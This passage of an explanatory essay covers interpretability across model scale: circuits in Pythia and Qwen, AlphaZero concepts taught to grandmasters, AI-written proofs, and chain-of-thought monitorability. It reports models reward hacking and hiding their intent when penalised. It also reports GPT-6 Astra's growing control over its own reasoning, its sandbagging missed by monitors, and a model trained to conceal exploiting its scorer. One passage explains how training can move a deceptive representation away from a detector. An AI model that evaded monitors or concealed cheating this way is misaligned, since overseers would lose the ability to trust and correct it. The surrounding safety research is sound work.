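| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen models needed far fewer heads than the Pythia models of similar size, and neither family shows a steady trend with size. The result for facts depends on which facts the researcher used. When the researcher tested each Pythia model on all the facts it answered correctly, the number of heads needed fell from 135 in the smallest model to 4 in the largest. On the facts that all three models answered correctly, the number fell and then rose again. These results are some evidence against the assumption that circuits always become more spread out as models grow.

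The evidence that attention design is the reason is much weaker. This is a preprint by a single author, and the two families differ in training data and methods as well as attention. The prompts used to ask for facts also differed, with plain statements for Pythia and questions for Qwen. Venkatesh acknowledges that only a controlled comparison of matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate the effect of the design.

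The paper is also inconsistent about one of its main claims. According to the text, eight heads had to be disabled in the smallest Qwen model on the facts task but only one in each of the larger two, which would mean that the circuit suddenly became more concentrated with size. The table of results gives one for all three. While the two disagree, the number of heads can't be used as evidence of a sudden change. The models did differ in a separate test, where disabling the first layer's attention reduced accuracy by 36 per cent in the smallest model and by more than 90 per cent in the other two.

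The counting method may also exaggerate the contrast. In the largest Qwen model, 28 heads share four sets of keys and values, so disabling one set disrupts seven heads, whereas disabling a head in Pythia affects only that head. Some of the concentration could therefore come from removing more of the model at each step.

A small number also doesn't mean that anyone understands the circuit. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the very first layer. That layer may prepare the text for almost everything the model does later, so disabling the head could ruin many unrelated abilities. In the paper, disabling a random head elsewhere did no damage, but the researcher would also need to check that the model can still do other things without the important head to show that it belongs to a circuit for facts.

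If the effect of attention design survives a controlled test, the circuits of most frontier models may be easier to locate than their size suggests. Venkatesh notes that most of these models already share keys and values in this or a similar way to save memory. Researchers would still have to work out what the components do, which proved difficult in the study of Chinchilla.

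## Can people learn what superhuman systems know?

Studies of vision and language models are a poor test of the last part of Olah's curve, where concepts become alien, because they mostly look at abilities that people share, such as recognising a dog or completing a sentence about Paris. Chess and Go programs are a better test because they have beaten the best players for years, and people have studied both games long enough to leave a good record of what humans already knew. Olah guessed that AlphaGo Zero's concepts would be new to people, but that people could learn them with effort.

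### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and estimates the result of the game and a probability for each move. A search procedure then explores possible continuations, running the network on each new position it reaches. During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

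In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's neural network represents concepts that chess players use, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They wrote 116 concepts themselves and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that judges positions with a formula written by people. For each layer, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the layer's activity that predicts the concept, on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the score so that guessing gets 0 and perfect prediction gets 1, so a probe that is right 75 per cent of the time scores 0.5.

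Many of the concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps into its million-step training. After that point, the probes' accuracy rose quickly across roughly the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers, then levelled off. The later blocks may be used to choose the move, or may compute something that was not on the researchers' list of concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that AlphaZero's evaluations at first depended mainly on material (which pieces each side has), and that king safety and mobility became important much later.

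This is better evidence for convergence than the agreement between vision and language models. Those models learned from photographs and text that people made, whereas AlphaZero had only the rules of chess, so the game must have produced the overlap. But AlphaZero's play developed differently from human play. It began with different openings and tried a greater variety of moves.

A probe shows that information is present in a form that is easy to read, but not that the network uses it. The match with human concepts was also usually incomplete, though some of the mismatches are informative. In 12 positions, the probe for Stockfish's overall score was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's own formula, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The network had probably already allowed for the capture, while the formula had not.

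As AlphaZero got stronger, its activity matched Stockfish's measure of threats more and more closely, and then less closely, somewhat as Olah's curve would predict. Something similar happened to one measure of material, which became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. But Stockfish's measures are rough formulas, and a grandmaster's idea of a threat is much richer. AlphaZero may have departed from the formula while still representing threats in a way a grandmaster would understand.

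### Searching for concepts that people lack

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and then teach them to some of the world's best players.

They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that the network represents as a direction in its activity. They looked for concepts that explain a plan rather than a single position. To find suitable positions, they compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61 per cent of the points. They kept the positions where the two versions preferred different moves, since those were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

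In each position, AlphaZero's search had produced a preferred line of play and others that it had rejected. The researchers looked for a direction that scored higher on the preferred line than on a rejected one at every step. Suppose three numbers in the network's activity are (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 1, 3) on the rejected line. The direction (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 1, so it separates them. Many other directions would too, so the researchers chose the one whose numbers had the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This favours directions that involve few neurons. They also compared the preferred line with lines that branched off from it a move or two later, to avoid picking up differences unrelated to the plan. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the comparison.

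This gave them many candidates, including concepts that people already had and others that fitted only one position. They used two filters.

To filter the concepts for teachability, the researchers used an early version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, they chose the latest version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating it. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. In 50 passes through a small set of examples, students made progress that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

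To filter for novelty, the researchers compared AlphaZero's own games with grandmasters' games. When the network processed positions from its own games, the activity in one late layer spanned 8,269 independent directions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set of games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

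The second filter measures what grandmasters play, which can differ from what they know, since a player might understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

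| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

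One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, inviting Black to chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, then retreated to e3. The bishop reaches the same square, but the pawn move has weakened Black's king. Four moves later, in one continuation, AlphaZero gives up its queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. After this sacrifice, White is better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't.

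AlphaZero surprised the grandmasters with how it combined familiar ideas, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. One grandmaster called a plan from the same concept useful but "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

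The researchers also admit that it is hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. So a grandmaster can get better at finding AlphaZero's moves even though nobody, including the researchers, can state the concept behind them. This may not matter much in chess, where much of what experts know is hard to put into words. But an auditor would need to be able to explain what the network is doing, as well as recognise the right answer in new cases.

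### What the scores leave open

The evidence of learning is weaker than the published statistics make it look. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of how far chance could move the average) of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But eight scores rose, three stayed the same and two fell, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and those changes vary too much for so small an error. If the error comes from the differences between concepts, it must be at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. As a cruder check, if rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten scores that changed would have risen about 5 per cent of the time. The grandmasters probably did improve, but the study is too small to be sure.

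Even a real improvement would have more than one possible explanation, because there was no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply learn to distrust the obvious move and look for a quiet one. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely for players who look for unusual moves all the time. But in their experiment with student networks, students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The chosen puzzles may therefore be good training material in general, whatever concept they illustrate.

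The study could have included a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. If the group that studied the concepts had done better, that would have been evidence that the concepts themselves mattered. Each grandmaster also studied a different set of concepts, so we can't tell whether the first grandmaster improved most because of the player or because of the concepts.

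Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly from a few examples. This filter would probably have discarded any concepts that take people years to learn, or that people can't learn at all, before a grandmaster saw them. The study discarded 97.6 per cent of candidate concepts, but many of these were already known or too narrow to be useful, so it doesn't estimate what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It also looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity.

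For the concepts that survived, the main obstacle was the effort of learning them, which was modest. World champions made progress on most of them in limited time, which fits the gentle start of Olah's slope. There is also some sign that excessive length was an obstacle. Whether the queen sacrifice works depends on more lines of play than a player can examine at the board, though AlphaZero's search can examine them, so someone could understand the idea completely and still be unable to tell when it is sound.

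### Moves and internals in Go

People can learn from what a system does without looking inside it. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's internal activity to choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters studied its moves. A coach could have built a similar course from positions where AlphaZero and strong players disagree. No group of players took a course built that way, so the study doesn't show how much the internal activity contributed.

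The largest body of evidence about learning from moves comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, surprised commentators with its 37th move in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined how professionals played before and after such programs appeared, using more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The study used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with their chance after the moves the program would have made. This required 58 billion hypothetical game patterns.

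Professional players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became more closely associated with good decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to give up traditional strategies and explore.

The study compares different periods, so other changes in professional Go could have contributed to the result. It also uses the programs to judge the quality of play, so a player who memorised an opening that a program rates highly would get a better score even without understanding why it was good. The study is strong evidence that people can use knowledge from a superhuman system, but it doesn't measure how much of that knowledge they understand.

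There is much less evidence about whether people can learn from the internals of Go programs. When Filan reviewed *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from studying those internals, and he wasn't sure whether anyone had tried hard enough. He suggested testing whether a program has learned the exact theory that mathematicians have worked out for the last stage of a Go game. As far as he knew, nobody had checked.

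Researchers have since looked inside Go programs for concepts taken from players' written comments, in work that McGrath and colleagues cite. Like McGrath's own probes, this method can show that a program has concepts people already use, but it isn't designed to find new ones. The chess study comes closest to answering Filan's challenge, because researchers at least used the program's internals to help choose what people would learn.

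Go therefore doesn't show any of the three kinds of failure. Professionals improved by studying moves and win estimates, and their improvement isn't evidence that the programs' remaining advantage consists of concepts people can't grasp. That advantage may come largely from search, since a program can examine far more continuations than a person. A position can take a million variations to evaluate without involving any concept that people can't understand.

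### Proofs that a machine can check

Learning from a machine is harder in mathematics than in Go, because a Go player can copy a good move and win with it, but mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

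International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed solution to a problem about operator algebras from the 1940s. Another manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's zeros in a certain strip have a real part of exactly 1/2, and the manuscript claims the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who proved this would be certain of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

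Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a proof assistant like the one Gonthier used for the four-colour theorem. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number of formalised results at about 300. The reports differ in whether they count results, families or manuscripts, so we can't tell what share of the total this is. Someone still has to check that each formalised statement is the one mathematicians care about, since a small change in a definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one.

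People had barely begun to confirm the results in the days after the release. International Business Times reported that the mathematical community had not confirmed the major claims, and that the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed the findings. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors. It soon retracted or amended several papers, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

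### Whether mathematicians can follow the ideas

Early reactions suggest that some of the papers are very hard to read. An Information Age article describes a senior colleague of its author who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the solution so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Tom's Hardware reports researchers' complaints about nonsensical explanations and formulas, and a worry that mathematicians may be unable to build on these results because they don't know how the model reached them.

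These are a few first impressions, and a paper can be unreadable for several reasons. The proof may be wrong, in which case there is nothing to understand. It may be right but badly written, with steps out of order and no indication of which ones matter. Or it may rest on an idea new to everyone in the field. A reader who gives up after a few pages can't tell which of these is true. A valid Lean proof would rule out most errors but leave the other two possibilities open.

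There is some evidence that bad writing is part of the problem. The Free Press Journal notes that people edited the paper on the zeta function to make it more readable. Human mathematicians also write obscure papers, and their colleagues can take years to produce a version that others can teach.

A Lean proof also can't contain a concept that is impossible to state in human mathematics. Any new object in it must be defined in terms of objects that Lean already has, and a patient reader could trace these definitions back to ones they know. A mathematician might still fail to grasp the concept, just as people can write down a network's weights without understanding them. But the mathematician would at least know exactly what they had failed to grasp, which an auditor of a network usually doesn't.

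Mathematicians disagree about how much the missing understanding matters. A theorem can be useful to people who have never read its proof, and they often cite such theorems. But new methods are often more valuable than the result they were invented for, and people can't learn them from a proof that nobody can follow. More than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned, in an open letter reported by Hindustan Times, that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. After the release, the prominent mathematician Terence Tao shared a statement from a group that objected to the publication of over 700 files at once and called for a science centred on human understanding, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. These objections concern the purpose of mathematics and aren't evidence that people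 are unable to understand the proofs.

A fair test would take months. Experts could study a few of the formalised proofs, explain the main idea of each to colleagues, and try to use it on a different problem. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI, which could provide such a test. If, after several years, specialists could still only repeat the steps, that would be the first serious sign of a concept people can't grasp.

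This collection probably contains few such concepts. Mediafax reports that before the release, the mathematician Timothy Gowers said AI systems had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within a year. By that description, the model is much faster than the best mathematicians, but its ideas may not be far beyond theirs. Outsiders also can't study its internals, because OpenAI hasn't released the model or the prompts, and they have summaries of its reasoning for only ten of the families.

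The manuscripts do illustrate how human understanding could fail for lack of time. If a specialist needed a month to understand each family of results, the 372 families would take one person 31 years. Several hundred specialists could divide them up and finish within a few months, so the profession could handle the current collection. But a month is about 160 working hours, and the model needed the equivalent of about three hours for an average result. If it continued at that rate, mathematicians would fall further behind every week, even if they could understand every proof they had time to read. Christiano and colleagues had the same worry about scientific knowledge in general.

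## Does written reasoning stay readable as models grow stronger?

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text gives people a second view of how a model reaches its answer, and they can read it without a sparse autoencoder. In Olah's comparison with software, it is like a log that a program prints as it runs, which can be very useful but can also leave things out.

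A model's written reasoning tends to be informative because the model can do only a limited amount of work between one token and the next. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in the largest models. When a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers can do, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. If each of 100 layers does one step, a problem with 1,000 sequential steps takes ten passes, so the model has to write at least nine tokens before it can answer. A problem with 80 steps fits in one pass, so the model can leave its chain of thought empty or fill it with anything.

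### Legible, faithful and monitorable

A chain of thought is legible if people can follow it, faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader, usually another model, can use it to tell what the first model is doing. A text can have one of these properties without the others. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers asked the model a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The text is legible but doesn't show how the model found the answer.

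A monitor can also succeed when the written reasoning is far from complete, because one plain statement of a plan to cheat on a task is enough to raise an alarm. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often stated such plans as plainly as "Let's hack".

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade chains of thought on two questions: whether a person could follow the text, and whether it contained all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. They checked the grader on texts they had degraded, then applied it to several frontier models on difficult benchmarks. The models scored high, but a model could settle on an answer first and then write a sound argument for it, which would pass both tests without being faithful. The researchers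 say their method can't replace tests of models that deliberately evade a monitor.

### Faithfulness and model size

Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested faithfulness by cutting the written reasoning short or corrupting it, then checking whether the model's answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably not relied on the reasoning. Scores ranged from under 10 per cent to over 60 per cent across tasks, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). On many tasks, more capable models relied on their reasoning less, and Lanham and colleagues suggested using smaller models where faithfulness mattered.

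Faithfulness on their measure rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell, which looks a little like Olah's curve. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests a simpler explanation, that larger models may already store in their weights the knowledge that the chain of thought spells out. An adult who writes out the working for 12 × 12 would still answer 144 without it, but that doesn't make the working false. So the fall may mean that larger models needed the text less, not that the text misdescribed what they did. That would still make monitoring harder, because a model can leave out whatever it doesn't need to write.

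Those models came before the reasoning models that companies began releasing in late 2024, which learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for success. The survey cites several studies that found reasoning models more faithful than other models, as well as early work that found larger models generally more faithful. But *TRACE* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models usually did not mention the hints they had exploited. Reasoning models may well be more faithful than other models and still omit the fact a monitor most needs.

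### Strange words

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's written reasoning odd. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers found that models used words such as "illusions" consistently, but with a meaning that was unclear to a reader.

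The UK government's AI Security Institute examined Astra's reasoning for OpenAI's system card. It found that the reasoning was more compressed and had more unclear phrases than that of OpenAI's two previous models, although people could generally still understand it. The institute expected more context to explain some of these phrases but not all. It tested only single exchanges, but had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in long tasks.

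Strange text is much better evidence of shorthand than of alien concepts. One of OpenAI's examples is a physics problem about particles that decay as they fly towards a detector. A third of them arrive when their Lorentz factor, which rises with speed, is about 20, and the question is what factor would let two-thirds arrive. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had instructions to alternate capital and small letters, and apparently avoided the difficulty by using hardly any letters. Its calculation was a single line:

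20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)

Most people couldn't understand this line, but a physics student could expand it. The particles must travel ln 3 / ln 1.5, or about 2.7, times as far on average before they decay. At these speeds that distance is nearly proportional to the Lorentz factor, so the factor has to rise from 20 to about 54. The line leaves out the explanation but uses only textbook concepts.

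A private term that a model uses consistently could be shorthand of the same kind. Researchers could show that it stood for an alien concept only if experts who had studied many examples still couldn't predict when the model would use it, and if replacing it with the best available paraphrase made the model's answers worse. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the particular phrasing of the reasoning encoded information and found evidence that it didn't, though only in the models of 2023. Ordinary words don't guarantee ordinary concepts either. Gemma's use of "lack" to mean a short answer, for example, would have looked unremarkable in a chain of thought.

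### What a monitor can detect

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) presents a set of tests for monitorability. In some, the researchers change the model's task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps a model took through a maths problem, or predict a property of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats.

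The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and clears 90 per cent of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and monitors that read them did much better than monitors that were given only the model's actions. Monitorability showed no material decline on average over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. However, on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

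### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra for most text lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing, and left out evidence the monitor needed. In three tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of the same length.

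In one test, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what looked like an independent reason for them. In a coding test, Astra often described a workaround as a normal way of organising code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a rule. OpenAI does not consider this wording proof of deliberate concealment. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reported that Astra is more likely to conceal its reasoning intentionally, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

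OpenAI and the UK institute also measured two abilities that could help a model evade a monitor. One is controlling its chain of thought, such as writing it only in lower-case letters when asked. The other is solving maths problems without writing anything first. The institute measured this second ability by how long a human would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
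|---|---|---|---|
| Control of reasoning 750 to 1,250 tokens long (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control of reasoning (UK institute) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Maths without written reasoning (UK institute) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first row contradicts a reassuring result from six months earlier. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the models in a March 2026 study succeeded in controlling their reasoning less than 10 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported then that larger models had more control, but that further training and longer reasoning reduced it. OpenAI found that Astra's control instead increased during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to work without writing out its reasoning, and is still investigating why control increased. The institute warns that its figure of 30.9 minutes may be too high if Astra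 had seen some of the problems in training.

When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, monitors that read only its chain of thought sometimes missed serious misbehaviour. Monitors that also saw its actions usually did much better, though they were poor at recognising deliberate underperformance. But Astra couldn't hide long reasoning when OpenAI gave it secret maths problems that took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor with full access detected the work every time. This fits the argument from the number of layers, since a model has to write out some of its work on a problem too long for one pass.

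In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He expects such monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some sabotage attempts. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on an OpenAI study of the models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. In some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so this control is only an indirect sign of risk.

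### Why models write less

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI attributes the loss of transparency to growing capability as well as to design, training methods and efforts to save computation. Every token takes time and money to generate, so developers have reason to prefer a model that reaches the same answer with fewer tokens.

Reinforcement learning can make written reasoning less readable if it rewards only the final answer, because models then have no incentive to keep their reasoning complete or in ordinary language. Developers could also reward readable reasoning, but OpenAI found in 2025 that this can backfire. When it penalised models for writing about cheating, they continued to cheat in most cases but stopped mentioning their intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong pressure on the chain of thought, and its policy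 is to keep the graders that assign rewards from judging it.

OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally broken the policy by grading the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company is fairly confident that grading put no significant pressure on Astra's reasoning. If so, keeping graders away from the reasoning may be necessary, but it was not enough to prevent the decline.

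A change in design could have larger effects. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, looping lets a model compute for longer before it produces each token, which may make its reasoning sparser and harder to follow. In the earlier example, a model that ran its 100 layers four times could do 400 steps per token, so it would need to write only two intermediate tokens for the 1,000-step problem instead of nine.

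A model could go further and pass its internal activity back to the first layer without writing any words. Its intermediate result would then be a list of thousands of numbers, and a monitor would have to rely on researchers' incomplete methods for reading a model's internals. Several experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow the steps.

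OpenAI said in September that it was quite confident Astra's design had not caused the model's greater control over its reasoning. The November study linked design to the loss of transparency. Both can be true, because a model's reasoning can become less transparent when the model writes less of it, regardless of how well the model follows instructions about the text.

### More room to write

Stronger models might be easier to monitor if developers let them write longer chains of thought. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. On this evidence, how easily a model of a given capability can be monitored depends partly on how much computation developers are willing to use.

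The results for Astra support this only in part. Longer reasoning restored much of Astra's monitorability, but a model given a larger reasoning budget doesn't necessarily use it. In one set of tests, Astra wrote fewer reasoning tokens than Sol at every matched budget above zero. A larger budget also wouldn't help with tasks that a model can complete in a single pass, and the maths results suggest that models can complete increasingly long tasks this way.

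A company that pays for longer reasoning also risks losing customers to faster and cheaper rivals. In July 2025, around forty researchers, including some at OpenAI and Google, called chain-of-thought monitorability a new and fragile opportunity (TNW, 2026). After the reports about Astra's design, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's research leaders agree that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

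## Do the safety benefits come before the limit?

People may not need to understand every AI system. If interpretability helps them make the first human-level systems safe, and those systems help make later ones safe, a limit on human understanding beyond that point would do less harm. Hubinger drew this argument from Olah's curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He wrote that if the curve is roughly right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not very far past it. He thought this would still be valuable if AI progress is continuous.

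Gradual progress matters because it gives researchers time to study systems that are more capable than people but still interpretable. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of ability and interpretability works on systems that score up to 120. If each generation gains 5 points, researchers can study four generations above human level before their methods fail. If each gains 50 points, systems might go from 90 to 140, and researchers would never see one between 100 and 120.

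The argument also depends on several other assumptions:

- People can read the concepts of systems near human level.
- Reading some of those concepts makes a system safer, even if much of it stays unexplained.
- Researchers have working tools by the time such systems arrive.
- The systems don't hide anything from the tools.
- A system reaches human level in most areas at about the same time.

The evidence on whether scale makes networks clearer is mixed. Volunteers found no gain across nine vision models, but Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger system, had some very clear features. Whether this clarity is enough depends on what people want to do with the explanations.

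### Four routes to safety

Olah gave Hubinger four ways in which interpretability could help, and ranked auditing as the most important. Developers would examine a model before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and try again. Ideally they would also audit it during training. Hubinger added that this works as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools.

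The second was deliberate design. Developers mostly improve networks by trial and error, and Olah hoped they would instead work out why a network succeeds and use that understanding to design the next one. He also expected attitudes to change. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood might not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when nobody had analysed one.

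Better design could also speed up AI development. In the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, one reader worried that partial understanding might be enough to build a powerful system but not a safe one. Olah replied that trial and error was so effective that understanding would have to improve a lot to be as useful for development. He therefore expected the safety benefits to come well before any speedup.

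The third route was feedback on process, in which developers could reward a network for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer itself. Olah and his co-authors had warned that a network trained this way might learn to look right in the researchers' interface without being right.

Suppose, for example, that a network represents an intention to deceive as the direction (1, 0), and a detector reads the first number. Training penalises the network when that number is high. Training can lower the penalty by removing the intention, or by moving its representation to (0, 1), where the first number is zero. Both changes reduce the penalty equally, so it doesn't favour honesty on its own. OpenAI saw a similar effect when it penalised models for writing about cheating in their reasoning, and they mostly kept cheating without mentioning it. Developers could keep some detectors out of training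 and use them only for tests, but they would have to stop training whenever the model failed a test. If they kept adjusting the training until the model passed, they would be selecting for models that evade those detectors too.

The last route was to use models as microscopes. People would train a network to predict data, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, so the network would never act in the world. Hubinger contrasts using Google Translate with having all the knowledge of language stored inside it. Olah thought microscopes would probably lose out to systems that act for themselves, unless the leading developers were far enough ahead to accept the disadvantage for a while.

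These uses make very different demands on interpretability:

| Use | What people need to understand | If the relevant concepts become alien |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault in an audit | Something connected with the fault | Harder, unless the fault also involves familiar concepts |
| Ruling out a fault in an audit | Nearly everything that could cause it | Probably impossible without help |
| Deliberate design | The part they want to improve | Slower |
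| Feedback on process | Every way to satisfy the detector without behaving better | Very risky |
| Microscopes | The concept they want to learn | More to gain, but more work |

The timing argument is therefore strongest for finding faults and learning individual concepts, which can succeed with low coverage. It is weakest for certifying that a system is safe, because researchers have never come close to full coverage of a large model.

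### Auditing games

Olah's team at OpenAI tested its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly changed a network, for example so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that auditors who could reliably find these changes would also catch faults that nobody had planted. When Filan reviewed Hubinger's post, he asked how often the auditors had won since, which the post didn't include.

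In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send it messages.

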